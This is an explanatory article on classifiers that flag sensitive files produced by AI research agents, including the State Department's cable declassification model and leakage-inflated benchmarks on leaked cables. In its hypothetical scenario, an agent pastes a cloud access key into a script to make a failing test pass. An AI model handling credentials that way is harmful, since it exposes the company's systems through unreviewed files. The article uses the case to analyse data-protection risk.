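# Automated sensitivity labeling and data-loss prevention for research produced by AI agents

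## What research agents produce and how a sensitivity check is scored

Automated sensitivity labeling uses software to determine how restricted a file should be and mark it accordingly. The mark, called a sensitivity label, is machine-readable, so other programs can act on it, for example by refusing to open the file for a contractor or preventing it from being emailed outside the company. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data as people or programs use, send or copy it, and blocks, warns about or records transfers that the organization forbids. Both technologies developed around documents that people write, such as contracts, memos and spreadsheets.

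A research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps, such as writing code, running experiments and reporting results, with little human help. Every step leaves behind files, called research artifacts. Some contain passwords or customers' details, and some contain the discovery itself. Agents produce these files faster than anyone can read them, so protecting the sensitive ones depends on whether software can identify them.

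### One agent, one day

A hypothetical company sells design software to engineering firms and trains a small language model to answer its customers' support questions. The training costs too much, so a manager asks a research agent to find out whether choosing training examples differently would reduce the cost.

The agent first reads the existing training code, some notes from an earlier project and a few hundred old support chats. Then it writes a dozen scripts. One of them fetches the chats from the company's cloud storage, which requires an access key, and the agent pastes the key into the script because a test failed without it. The agent then runs forty experiments. Each has a configuration file that sets details such as the amount and order of the data, a file of measurements, and a file of console output, the text a program prints as it runs. Run 17 crashes on a malformed chat, and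 the error message includes the full chat. The chat contains a customer's name, her phone number and a passage she had pasted from the specification of a turbine part, which is technical data that export-control law forbids the company to send abroad without a license.

In the afternoon the agent gathers the measurements into a results table. Run 31 stands out because it matches the old model at about half the training cost. The agent builds a notebook, a document that mixes code, its output and commentary, and writes a six-page report. It also posts a summary to a forum where staff and other agents share findings. The software around the agent has stored the agent log, a record of everything the agent read, reasoned, ran and received back. The log therefore holds the access key, the phone number, the turbine specification and the reasoning behind run 31, and probably anything else sensitive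 from the day's work.

That makes 136 files: three for each of the forty runs, twelve scripts, the table, the notebook, the report and the log.

Real research agents leave a similar trail. On its Alignment Science Blog, the AI company Anthropic describes a team of agents that post their findings to a shared forum and upload snapshots of their code to a storage system. Anthropic keeps these records outside each agent's sandbox, the isolated workspace where it runs, so an agent cannot delete them by accident. This is sensible for research, but it also means that an access key in an upload may stay there until a person removes it.

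Some of these files are published deliberately. *Kosmos* (2025), which presents an AI system for autonomous scientific discovery, links to the system's reports and to the notebooks behind its plots. A notebook keeps its output next to its code, so sharing one for a chart also shares whatever else the code printed.

### Four kinds of sensitive content

The invented agent's files contain four kinds of sensitive material: credentials, personal or customer data, legally restricted information and algorithmic insights. Software can spot some of these much more easily than others.

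Credentials are strings that grant access, such as passwords, access keys and private encryption keys. Machines usually generate them in a fixed format. For instance, GitHub's classic personal access tokens consist of `ghp_` followed by 36 more characters. A program can search for that format without understanding the rest of the file. Passwords that people make up have no fixed format.

Personal or customer data identifies a person or belongs to a client. Some of it also has a recognizable format, such as phone numbers, email addresses and payment card numbers. Payment card numbers end in a check digit, which a program can use to test whether the number is well formed. Names are harder to detect, and a phrase like "the only apprentice at the Bergen plant" can identify someone without containing a name or number.

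Information is legally restricted when a law, a court or a contract limits how it can be handled, regardless of whom it concerns. Examples include state secrets, sealed court filings and the turbine specification from run 17. That specification reads like any other, but it is restricted because of a regulation and who might receive it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It contrasts them with a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are a digital object that a company can lock away, but an insight is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and a few lines of code or a glance at a screen can be enough to convey it.

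In the invented case, the insight is a rule for which support chats to leave out of training. It appears in four lines of one script, one row of the results table, and one sentence of the report. The 39 less successful runs also have some value to a competitor because they show what is not worth trying.

No search pattern will find those four lines. Credentials have a fixed format because some system issues millions of them and has to recognize them later, but an insight appears once and has no standard format. The four lines would also stop being secret if a rival published the same rule, even though the text hadn't changed. To judge them correctly, a program would need information about what the rest of the field already knows.

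### How much there is to check

Public figures on volume mostly concern code. Anthropic's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The AI-written share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the fall of 2025 and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Human developers at Google then review that code.

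Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, gave a more sober account in October 2026. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that people were still involved even where parts of the work are becoming automatic.

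The 88% figure is reassuring about human control but less reassuring about leaks. A person who steers a code change tells the agent what to build and checks whether it works, which doesn't require reading the files for a stray access key. Merged code is also the most closely supervised research artifact because a reviewer checks it before it enters the codebase, whereas run 17's console output goes into the storage folder unreviewed. None of these figures counts logs, notebooks or abandoned experiments, which far outnumber the scripts in the hypothetical agent's day.

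Code review, where reviewers look mainly for bugs, is already the slow part of software development, and Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls it the next bottleneck. Something similar is happening in science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week and that they spend most of this time on more research, which presumably produces more files. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for verification of AI output.

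Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data consist mainly of benchmarks of what AI can do, which may miss whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps pace with its acceleration. They propose metrics to track this.

### Judging, labeling, enforcing

Protecting a file usually takes three steps. A person or program judges whether the file is sensitive and in what way. That judgment is attached to the file as a label. A rule then acts on the label, for example by making the email system refuse the attachment or the storage system hide the folder. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software sometimes skips the label and inspects the content as it is being sent, judging it and enforcing the rule in one step.

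In an ordinary office, the person who writes a document judges how sensitive it is, because she knows what is in it, and picks a label from a menu. Enforcement is automatic, but people write the rules in advance and handle exceptions, such as a lawyer who has to send a sealed filing to the court. If software judges sensitivity instead, people still have to define what counts as sensitive and decide doubtful cases. Someone should also reread a sample of the files the software let through.

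With a research agent, the arrangement fails at the judging step, because no human author knows what is in the files. The manager who set the task may well have read the report, but she has not opened the console output of run 17 and has no reason to. A reviewer who needs three minutes per file would take almost seven hours to check the day's 136 files, so one agent would fill one reviewer's day, even without the extra time needed to read the agent log properly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment with nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Nine agents like the one in this example would produce 1,224 files a day and keep eight reviewers busy.

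Labels can also come too late. Agents in a team can read one another's posts and reuse one another's code within minutes. If a reviewer labels the script with the access key on Tuesday, several other agents may have copied it on Monday, and the label doesn't protect those copies. The company can hold every file until someone has judged it, but this stalls the agents. It can also release files at once and label them later, but rules that depend on labels can't act on those files in the meantime. Software that judged each file in seconds would avoid both problems if its judgments were good enough.

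### Scoring the judge

Suppose the company tests a classifier, a program that assigns documents to categories, here sensitive or not sensitive. It runs the classifier on 100 of the agents' files. A careful reviewer has already read them all and found 10 that are sensitive.

| | Truly sensitive | Not sensitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 82 | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

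The base rate is the share of all documents that are sensitive, 10 out of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of sensitive documents that the check catches, 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are sensitive, 8 out of 16, or 50%. Even with the same classifier, precision drops when the base rate is lower.

Accuracy, the share of all 100 documents that the classifier put in the right category, is 90%. This overstates how well the classifier works, since a program that flagged nothing would also score 90%.

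A false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and may stall an agent, but the reviewer can open the file, see that it is harmless and release it. The larger danger of false alarms is that people who see too many stop reading the warnings. A miss is one of the 84 unflagged files that nobody plans to open, so the company may learn of it only from the damage. How severe the damage is depends on what the file contains. The company can revoke a leaked access key as soon as it notices the leak, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a training method to a competitor or a customer's details to strangers.

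Most classifiers give each file a score, and the company chooses the cutoff above which a file is flagged. Suppose a lower cutoff flags 30 files and catches 9 of the 10 sensitive ones. Recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 30%. The lower cutoff misses one fewer sensitive file but raises 13 more false alarms (21 instead of 8), so it is the better choice if one miss is worse than 13 false alarms. That could go either way for a key that the company can revoke the same afternoon, but a miss in run 31 would almost certainly be worse.

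If the same proportions hold for nine agents producing 1,224 files in a day, the classifier with the original cutoff would flag about 196 files and miss about 24 sensitive ones. A reviewer would need nearly ten hours to read the flagged files. The lower cutoff would halve the misses to about 12 but increase the reading time to more than 18 hours.

These calculations all depend on the "Truly sensitive" column, which somebody has to fill in. This is fairly easy for credentials, since a key either works or doesn't. For algorithmic insights, the column records an opinion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organization decide which insights warrant protection, and two senior researchers at the same company could well disagree about whether the four lines in the agent's script do. A recall of 90% on insights would therefore mean that the program had flagged nine out of ten of the files that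 one particular group of people considered worth protecting.

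## The State Department's machine review of diplomatic cables

Since 2022 the US State Department has used a classifier to help decide which of its old classified diplomatic cables it can publish. Cables are the formal messages between Washington and US embassies and consulates. *State Department declassifies diplomatic cables using AI assistant* (Doubleday, 2023) describes a few from late 1997 that came through the machine review: a request to the embassies in India and Pakistan to assess those countries' economic weak points, a report from Sofia about discord in the Bulgarian Socialist Party, and a summary of Secretary of State Madeleine Albright's meeting with Nelson Mandela.

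Each of these cables received a classification label when it was written, and reviewers decide whether to remove it. Under Executive Order 13526 on classified information, records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years unless a review exempts them. Eric Stein, the official who proposed the program, described the old process at a public meeting on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). According to the transcript, the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), reviewers clicked through about 100,000 cables a year, one at a time, and declassified 98% to 99% of them.

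That routine could not last. Jeffery Charlston, who heads the division that does the reviews, wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that the division must handle more than 650,000 cables a year by 2030. Classified email comes next. The department produced about 12 million classified emails in 2018 alone, all due for review in 2043.

### From past decisions to a score

Five data scientists built the first version in about three months. They trained a classifier on the cables from 1995 and 1996 to reproduce the decisions that reviewers had made on them in 2020 and 2021. Then they tested it on the 1997 cables, which people had just reviewed by hand. The first attempts matched the reviewers' decisions only 50% to 60% of the time, partly because the names of embassies and consulates in the records needed cleaning up.

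The classifier partly replaced searches for a list of terms that reviewers called "dirty words," some of which were themselves classified. Those searches raised false alarms when an acronym appeared inside a longer word. Stein said the new model recognizes one person under several names and titles, which the old searches missed unless someone had typed in each variant.

The model gives each cable a score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 means the cable resembles those that people released, and a score near 1 means it resembles those they exempted. The State Department uses two cutoffs, rather than the one in the hypothetical company's classifier, and sends any cable that scores between them to a person. For the 1997 test, the model marked a cable for release only if it scored below 0.01 and for exemption only if it scored above 0.90, according to the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning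 for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023).

| 1997 cables | Marked for release | Left to a person | Marked exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and reviewers agreed | 48,361 | n/a | 719 |
| Model and reviewers disagreed | 346 | n/a | 164 |
| Total | 48,707 | 28,433 | 883 |

If the reviewers were right, the model was correct on 99.29% of the cables it marked for release, 81.43% of those it marked exempt, and 98.97% of the two groups combined. The department compared this with a baseline of 96.53%, the score for releasing every cable unread. That comparison slightly overstates the model's benefit, because the baseline covers all 78,023 cables while the model's score excludes the 28,433 hard ones on which it reached no decision. Releasing all the cables it did decide on would have scored 97.85%. The model cut the error rate on those cables by about half, from 2.15% to 1.03%, which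 is useful but less impressive than the 99% figure suggests. FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*, an article underwritten by Microsoft, reports only that the model matched human reviewers 97% to 99% of the time.

Reviewers had exempted 3.47% of the test cables, or about 2,700. The model confidently identified 719 of them, a recall of roughly a quarter. It marked 346, or about one in eight, for release and left the other 1,640 or so for people to review. The model is good at recognizing routine cables but not very good at finding secrets. Clearing away the routine cables lets people spend their time on a smaller set in which secrets are more common.

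The model wrongly released 346 cables and wrongly exempted 164, so it made about twice as many dangerous mistakes as safe ones. Charlston describes it as overprotective by design because its exemptions had a much higher error rate than its releases. Wrong releases were still more numerous because the model released 55 times as many cables as it exempted.

### The 1998 cables

In 2023 the department used the model on live work for the first time. Of the 121,536 cables from 1998, the model marked 72,891 for release and 1,427 for continued classification, and left 47,218 undecided. Computing the scores took about 20 minutes.

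Nobody knew the correct decisions for the 1998 cables. If the 1997 error rates held, about 518 of the 72,891 releases (0.71%) and about 265 of the 1,427 exemptions (18.57%) would be wrong, but the rates could have been different in 1998.

Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, the data scientists' own account, report that human reviewers then read all 1,427 exemptions and a sample of 1,587 releases. The reviewers agreed with 86.9% of the exemptions and would have released the other 187 or so. They agreed with 99.9% of the sampled releases, objecting to one or two, compared with about 11 expected at the 1997 rate.

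Both results beat the projection. The model may have done better on the 1998 cables, or its predictions may have influenced the reviewers. The department loaded those predictions into the reviewers' software, so a reviewer may well have known the model's conclusion before opening a cable. A person who reads a cable already marked for release, in a pile where nearly everything is harmless, will probably miss more sensitive material than one who sees no marking. An independent check would hide the model's predictions from the reviewer.

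People read every exemption, so a wrong one takes a few minutes to correct. They read only about one in 46 releases, even though nobody can undo a wrongful release. If 518 releases were wrong, the sample would catch about 11 and miss the other 507. Further checks look for highly classified material and private information before the department posts anything online.

After the first check, the data scientists retrained the model on the reviewers' answers and ran it again. (Charlston's article puts the retraining before the counts above. Stehle and colleagues put it after, which fits better because their first check covers exactly 1,427 exemptions.) The undecided share fell from 39% to 8%, and the share marked for release rose from 60% to 91%. In a second check, reviewers agreed with 99.5% of 2,037 releases. People reviewed about 20% of the year's cables, and the department accepted the model's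 decisions on the rest, around 97,000. If reviewers would have objected to half a percent of those, the department released about 490 cables that a person would have held back. Because the sample is small, the real number could be half that or nearly double.

In 2023, Jason Baron, a University of Maryland professor on the FOIA committee, told Stein that a system that is 98% accurate makes 20,000 errors on a million documents, and asked what happens when one of them is on the front page of the Washington Post. Stein admitted that he had no great answer. He asked whether the government should release nothing at all, and pointed out that people make mistakes too.

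Both have a point. Without the model, the department would face either a backlog or a much hastier human review of 650,000 cables in 2030. But the number of errors grows with the number of cables. If the model marked 60% of those cables for release at the 1997 error rate, about 2,800 a year would be wrongly released unless checks caught them.

### What counts as correct

These error rates measure how often the model disagreed with human reviewers. Stein said the team assumed the reviews of the 1995 and 1996 cables were perfect, and called that a risk. A model trained on those reviews learns the reviewers' mistakes along with their judgment, and the test can't detect mistakes that the model and the reviewers share. If a reviewer wrongly released a 1997 cable and the model did the same, the model's decision counts as a success in the table.

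When the model and the old decisions conflicted on the 1997 cables, the team took the conflicts back to the reviewers. David Kirby, who manages the department's electronic archive, said in the Office of Government Information Services transcript that in many cases the reviewers now sided with the model. Some of the 346 releases counted as wrong were therefore right, though Kirby didn't give a number. ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot* adds that some of the conflicts were data-quality problems and didn't involve judgment.

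The clearest measurement of human inconsistency came by accident, in the second check on the 1998 cables. Reviewers looked at 405 cables that the retrained model had marked exempt. The data scientists expected them to agree with 85% of the exemptions, but they agreed with 58.1%. Stehle and colleagues traced the gap to reviewers who had misread the declassification guidance, and report that reinforcing the policy resolved it. If so, a misreading led trained staff to reject about 110 more exemptions than expected, an error that could release sensitive information. I would be more comfortable with this explanation if they had also reported the agreement rate after the refresher, since blaming the reviewers is the more convenient conclusion for the people who built the model.

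Neither the 2023 presentation nor the 2024 account reports how often two reviewers disagree about the same cable. The department could easily measure this by having two people review the same few hundred cables independently. The model's 0.71% error rate is hard to interpret without that number. If reviewers disagree with one another on 1% of cables, the model already agrees with them as often as they agree with each other, and lowering its error rate further would only fit it to one reviewer's habits.

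### Changing topics and other agencies' secrets

Cables from 1995 and 1996 contain no examples a model could use to learn about the nuclear tests that India and Pakistan carried out in May 1998. Each new year of cables brings events, names and places that the training examples lack, a change data scientists call drift. A model trained on the older cables has to score the new ones by their resemblance to those examples.

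What counts as sensitive also changes over time, even though the cables don't. A cable about a minor politician becomes sensitive once he is president. Stein warned that the department can't treat everything about a country as safe just because it released similar material before. Officials deal with both problems by having people review a fresh sample each year and retraining the model on the results. They have also discussed asking the department's historians which world events the model should take into account. This approach is sensible, but people have to keep reviewing cables indefinitely, and a change in March may not reach the model until the next yearly round.

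A cable may also repeat information from another agency, such as the CIA or the Defense Department. The State Department has no authority to release that part and has to refer the cable to the agency concerned. Charlston reports in Perspectives on History that the algorithm handled such material poorly, and Stein said the model had failed on referrals because it had far fewer examples to learn from. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (June 2024) still listed the referrals model as something to improve. So when Stehle and colleagues report that 98% of the 1998 cables came out declassified, they mean that the State Department had no objection of its own.

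The department has since addressed the same problem with rules instead of a model. In *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver*, Powers (2026) tells other agencies that they no longer need to refer most State Department information dated 2006 or earlier. The exceptions include confidential sources, comments about members of royal families and certain arms-control negotiations. A simple search can catch some of these, because cables often mark a confidential source with the word "Protect". Others, such as a foreign official's candid remarks with "long term sensitivity", need a reader who understands why they would still cause harm.

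### The program since 2024

By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, and the department said the model had cut the volume for human reviewers by 80%, the same share as for the 1998 cables. The department had also begun trying the model on other files, such as memos.

In its 2025 report on FOIA, the State Department said it had used machine learning on the 1999 cables during 2024 and was still posting the 1997 cables online. It called the work a pilot, although Stein had described it as fully operational in 2023. The department was still only exploring the use of the model on other records. Published error rates appear to stop with the 1998 cables.

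Outside scrutiny has weakened too. The department used to brief a committee of historians on the program regularly, but it canceled the committee's September and December 2025 meetings, according to PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025). Meanwhile, the government's plans for AI have grown. In *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, Dent (2026) reported in September that it plans to have AI help black out passages in records released under FOIA, and warned that agencies might withhold even more as a result. In 2023, Stein had said that the technology was ready to redact only simple items such as names and email accounts.

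### Why cables are an easy case

Cables suit a classifier unusually well because they all have the same kind of header, the same tags and the same layout, and the format has changed little over the years. Kirby expected email to be "a whole different ball game" because an attachment can contain anything. A research agent's output is even harder to classify than email, since a model trained to recognize sensitive scripts would be poor at recognizing sensitive tables.

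The State Department also had more than 300,000 cables for training and testing, each with a trained reviewer's decision. A research lab has plenty of old files but no record of which ones were sensitive. At three minutes a file, one reviewer would need more than seven years to label 300,000 of them. Baron suggested that lawyers' document-search methods need far fewer labeled files, because they choose the most useful examples for people to label as they go. In his own research, machine-learning methods were only about 70% accurate at spotting material that reveals officials' deliberations before a decision. That category depends on the role a passage played, not on its vocabulary, and algorithmic insights look more like that kind of material than like cables.

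Reviewers could usually release or exempt a cable as a whole because, as Stehle and colleagues note, cables seldom need redaction. An agent log, however, may contain one access key among thousands of harmless lines, so using a single score for the whole file would mean either withholding everything or releasing the key.

Most secrets in the cables have expired after 25 years, so releasing everything would be right more than 96% of the time, but a training method is most valuable in the week an agent finds it. The lab also can't wait 20 weeks for a review, which is how long the State Department's cycle takes even with the model's help.

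A lab could adopt the pair of cutoffs immediately. Nine agents might produce 1,224 files in a day. If a model left 39% of them undecided, as the State Department's did on its first pass through the 1998 cables, people would have 477 files to read, or about 24 hours of work. At the 8% that the department's model reached after retraining, they would have 98 files, or about five hours of work. But the department could choose its cutoffs only because it had a full year of already decided cables on which to count the mistakes.

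## How leftover markings inflated accuracy on leaked cables

The State Department trained its model on decisions its own reviewers had made. Researchers outside the government have no such archive, so several groups have turned to leaked cables. WikiLeaks hosts 251,287 of them in its Public Library of US Diplomacy. Each cable still carries the classification that officials gave it when they wrote it, so a classifier can learn to predict that label from the text.

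Markings left in the text can make sensitivity classification look much easier than it is. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (August 2026) reported that a very simple classifier reached 99.0% accuracy on leaked cables that still contained officials' own markings, such as "(S)" for secret. After they removed the markings, the same kind of classifier scored 86.26%.

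### Seven labels reduced to two

The researchers wrote software that gathered more than 100,000 different cables from the collection. They reduced the seven labels officials had used to two. "Unclassified" and "Unclassified//For Official Use Only" became non-sensitive, and everything from "Limited Official Use" to "Secret//Noforn" (secret, and not for foreign nationals) became sensitive. They then drew a random sample, balanced to include nearly equal numbers of sensitive (8,387) and non-sensitive (7,613) cables.

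Classing cables marked "For Official Use Only" as harmless is debatable. The stated reason is that the label imposes no formal access restriction, but an official who chose it presumably didn't want the cable on a public website. Many research files belong in this middle grade. Few companies would post a notebook of failed experiments online, for example, even though it isn't a state secret. A classifier trained on this split learns to let such files through.

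### When the text contains the answer

US rules on classified documents, collected in eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, require a symbol in front of every portion of a document, usually every paragraph, with "(S)" for secret, "(C)" for confidential and "(U)" for unclassified. The highest symbol determines the label of the whole document. *Automated U.S. Diplomatic Cables Security Classification* (Alzhrani, Rudd and colleagues, 2017) describes the same pattern in the leaked cables, with the full label in the heading and a bracketed letter for each paragraph. A program can therefore work out a cable's label just by finding the highest paragraph marking.

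Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage, a term unrelated to the cables having leaked to WikiLeaks. The examples contain information about the answer that will be missing when the classifier is put to use. Training rewards a classifier for matching the labels by any means, and using the markings is the easiest way to do that. The classifier then has trouble with documents that nobody has marked yet.

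Zainab and colleagues removed three kinds of marking: the paragraph symbols, sentences such as "this cable is classified SECRET", and distribution notices such as "Not for Internet Distribution". They kept related words in ordinary sentences, for example in a cable about nuclear confidentiality agreements.

The classifier in the comparison was logistic regression on word counts, which ignores word order. It gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection and learns one number per word that moves the prediction toward or away from sensitive. It misclassified one cable in a hundred on the raw text and about one in seven on the cleaned text.

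That is a large effect. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) introduced five common kinds of leakage into tests on eight sets of tabular data. The worst three raised scores by 1.5 to 2.4 points on average. Those scores measure how well a classifier ranks cases, so they are only roughly comparable with accuracy. Sharma warned that labels hidden in operational fields could do far more damage, and paragraph symbols are close to an extreme case of this. Smaller leaks are common. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) cites a running survey that had listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

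Part of the 13-point drop may come from a change of sample rather than from removing the markings. Zainab and colleagues compare the raw collection with a finished sample that they drew and balanced by class after the cleaning, and they don't state that both scores come from the same cables.

The cleaning may also have missed the lines that begin "Classified By", "Reason" and "Declassify On". US rules require these lines in a classified document to name the official who classified it, the reason, and the date on which the classification ends. Unclassified cables don't need them. The lines don't fit any of the three kinds of marking that the researchers list. The researchers checked the 15 most telling words for each class and found only generic English, but this doesn't rule out weaker clues further down the list.

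A follow-up paper in September, *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026), reports that "classification rationale" tends to appear near the beginning and end of the same 16,000 cables. If that phrase includes the official's stated reason for classifying the cable, the cleaned text still contains part of the answer and even 86% is somewhat too high.

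### Six models on the cleaned text

The August paper compares six models by five-fold cross-validation. The researchers split the cables into five equal parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set once. Three of the models (logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes) use word counts. The other three, BERT (a language model from 2018) and its relatives RoBERTa and ELECTRA, process each word in the context of the words around it. The researchers trained these three further on the cables.

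| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.14% | 86.66% | 92.21% | 8.1% |
| ELECTRA | 88.57% | 87.24% | 90.70% | 9.9% |
| Support vector machine | 86.35% | 86.74% | 87.16% | 14.1% |
| Logistic regression | 86.26% | 86.41% | 87.25% | 13.9% |
| RoBERTa | 85.85% | 86.57% | 86.45% | 14.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 83.91% | 86.40% | 83.48% | 18.8% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of non-sensitive cables that a model flags. The paper doesn't report it, but it follows from the other figures and the size of the two groups. (In one passage the paper puts ELECTRA 2.25 points behind BERT in accuracy. The results above support the 0.57 points given elsewhere.)

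BERT ranks first, almost entirely because it raises fewer false alarms. All six models catch between 86.4% and 87.2% of the sensitive cables. An organization that replaced word counts with BERT would give its reviewers fewer harmless files to read but would miss about as many sensitive ones as before.

Length may account for some of the accuracy. The median sensitive cable has 276 words and the median non-sensitive one has 64, so a program using only word count could do fairly well. The researchers report that such a program was substantially less accurate than every model, but they give no figure. The September paper refers readers to the August paper for the full result, which isn't there. Unlike the leftover markings, the difference in length is a real feature of the cables, but it may not carry over to research projects, where a five-line script may hold an access key and a long file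 of measurements may hold nothing sensitive.

The three language models read only the first 256 tokens (word fragments) of each cable, or roughly 190 words. More than half of the sensitive cables are longer than that, so the models classified most of them without seeing the end. The September system also reads the last 256 tokens, but this explains little of its improvement. Combining BERT with RoBERTa on the first 256 tokens, with weights chosen for each cable, had already raised recall from BERT's 86.66% to 91.20%. Reading the end and reconciling it with the beginning raised recall to 92.01%, and using a small language model to settle disagreements on some long cables raised it to 93.54%.

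Even the small gain from reading the end may be partly spurious. Zainab and colleagues also tried reading two adjacent stretches from the start of each cable. This did slightly worse, which they attribute to missing the concluding assessments and the classification rationale near the end. By their account, then, some of the gain may come from text in which an official explains the label. Splitting each cable into four pieces lowered accuracy to 89.26%, which is discouraging for using such a system on agent logs with thousands of lines.

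The main classifier in the September paper misjudged 1,484 of the 16,000 cables at the usual cutoff. It made most of these mistakes with high confidence, often between 0.9 and 0.98, where many of its correct answers also fell. The State Department's pair of cutoffs depends on doubtful cables getting middling scores, so a large share of this classifier's mistakes would never reach a reviewer.

### Earlier classifiers trained on cables

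The first large experiment used cables that the government itself had released. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) describes classifiers trained on nearly a million declassified cables from the 1970s. Using the message text together with details such as sender and subject, the classifiers identified 90% of the cables that had carried any restriction, and fewer than 11% of the cables they flagged were false alarms. The researchers had trouble with "Limited Official Use", which had no clear definition, and doubted that any method could identify those cables reliably. Zainab and colleagues count the same label as sensitive and don't report how many such cables their sample contains.

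Souza and colleagues examined the classifier's apparent false alarms and found hundreds of cables that the database had mistakenly listed as unclassified. The text of one, about Japanese sensitivity over US inspections of a nuclear facility, clearly showed that it had been confidential. This is encouraging for the classifier, but it also suggests that some texts still carried their markings, which the classifier could have detected as easily as the researchers did.

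Using only the sender and recipient, a program could find 95% of the restricted cables in their data, although a third of those it flagged were harmless. Almost 15% of the cables about Middle Eastern countries were secret, compared with about 2% for Latin America. A classifier that learns to label cables involving Cairo as secret will score well on such data but will mislabel routine ones, such as an embassy's furniture order.

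Alzhrani, Rudd and colleagues (2016) were the first to train on the leaked cables, in *Automated Big Text Security Classification*. They sorted about 74,000 paragraphs from the embassies in Baghdad, London, Berlin and Damascus into unclassified, confidential and secret. They worked by paragraph because most paragraphs in a secret cable may be harmless. The bracketed letters supplied the labels, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers deleted those letters from the text. They computed their word statistics over the whole dataset, including the test set. Errors like this, which don't involve the labels, probably matter little, since Sharma and Roth both measured close to zero effect for similar ones, though on tabular data.

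The group's 2017 results make it unlikely that the letters were still there. The weakest F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was only somewhat above 0.5. A classifier with access to the letters would have scored far higher.

In a later paper, Alzhrani and others (2019) reported an F1 score of 0.91 on leaked cables with a neural network. Zainab and colleagues object that the paper doesn't describe removing markings, so the score can't be interpreted. In *CIDetector*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2020) rebuilt that network and trained it on 89,681 paragraphs from the same WikiLeaks library, where it reached at most 0.72. Because the two papers used different data, the gap doesn't show whether markings inflated the higher score, but it is a reason to distrust any single high score on these cables.

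To test how the models handle new material, Jiang and colleagues also removed all the paragraphs on one topic from the training data and then tested on that topic. When the missing topic resembled the others, the scores barely changed. When it was agriculture or narcotics, which had less in common with the rest, a standard model's score fell from 75.3% to about 67.8%, and their own model's fell from 82.5% to about 78.6%.

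### Why 92% precision becomes 10%

BERT's precision of 92.21% belongs to a collection in which more than half of the cables are sensitive. Few organizations have files like that. Recall and the false-alarm rate describe how the classifier treats each group separately, so in principle they can stay the same when the mix of files changes. Precision can't, because it compares the number of flags from one group with the number from the other:

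precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a lab has 10,000 files and 100 of them are sensitive, a base rate of 1%. BERT catches 86.66% of the sensitive files, or about 87, and misses 13. It also flags 8.1% of the 9,900 harmless files, or about 800. Roughly one in ten of the 886 or so flagged files is therefore sensitive. The table shows the same calculation for other base rates.

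| Sensitive share of 10,000 files | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% (the benchmark) | 4,543 | 699 | 384 | 92% |
| 10% | 867 | 133 | 726 | 54% |
| 1% | 87 | 13 | 799 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 806 | 1% |

The last three rows have nearly the same number of false alarms because almost all the files in each are harmless. At a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8.1% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct. State Department reviewers exempted 3.47% of cables, and at that base rate BERT's precision would be about 28%.

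This problem would not show up in the accuracy figure. At a base rate of 1%, BERT would classify about 92% of the 10,000 files correctly, a higher share than on the benchmark.

The September system, which had the best recall, would catch 94 of the 100 sensitive files instead of 87. Its false-alarm rate works out to about 11%, so it would also flag around 1,100 harmless files instead of 800. That is more than 40 additional false alarms for each additional sensitive file caught.

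These figures assume that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same for research files as for cables, which is optimistic for recall. The false-alarm rate could be higher or lower, because measurement files look nothing like diplomatic reports, and a classifier might correctly pass thousands of measurement files or flag them all.

### What a lab's own labels would teach

The obvious remedy is to train on the lab's own files. Suppose the hypothetical design-software company has 5,000 old documents that employees labeled by hand. Most of the sensitive ones use one report template with "Restricted" at the top of each page, and many mention Project Heron, the code name for an earlier effort to cut training costs. A classifier trained on four-fifths of these files would probably do very well on the rest.

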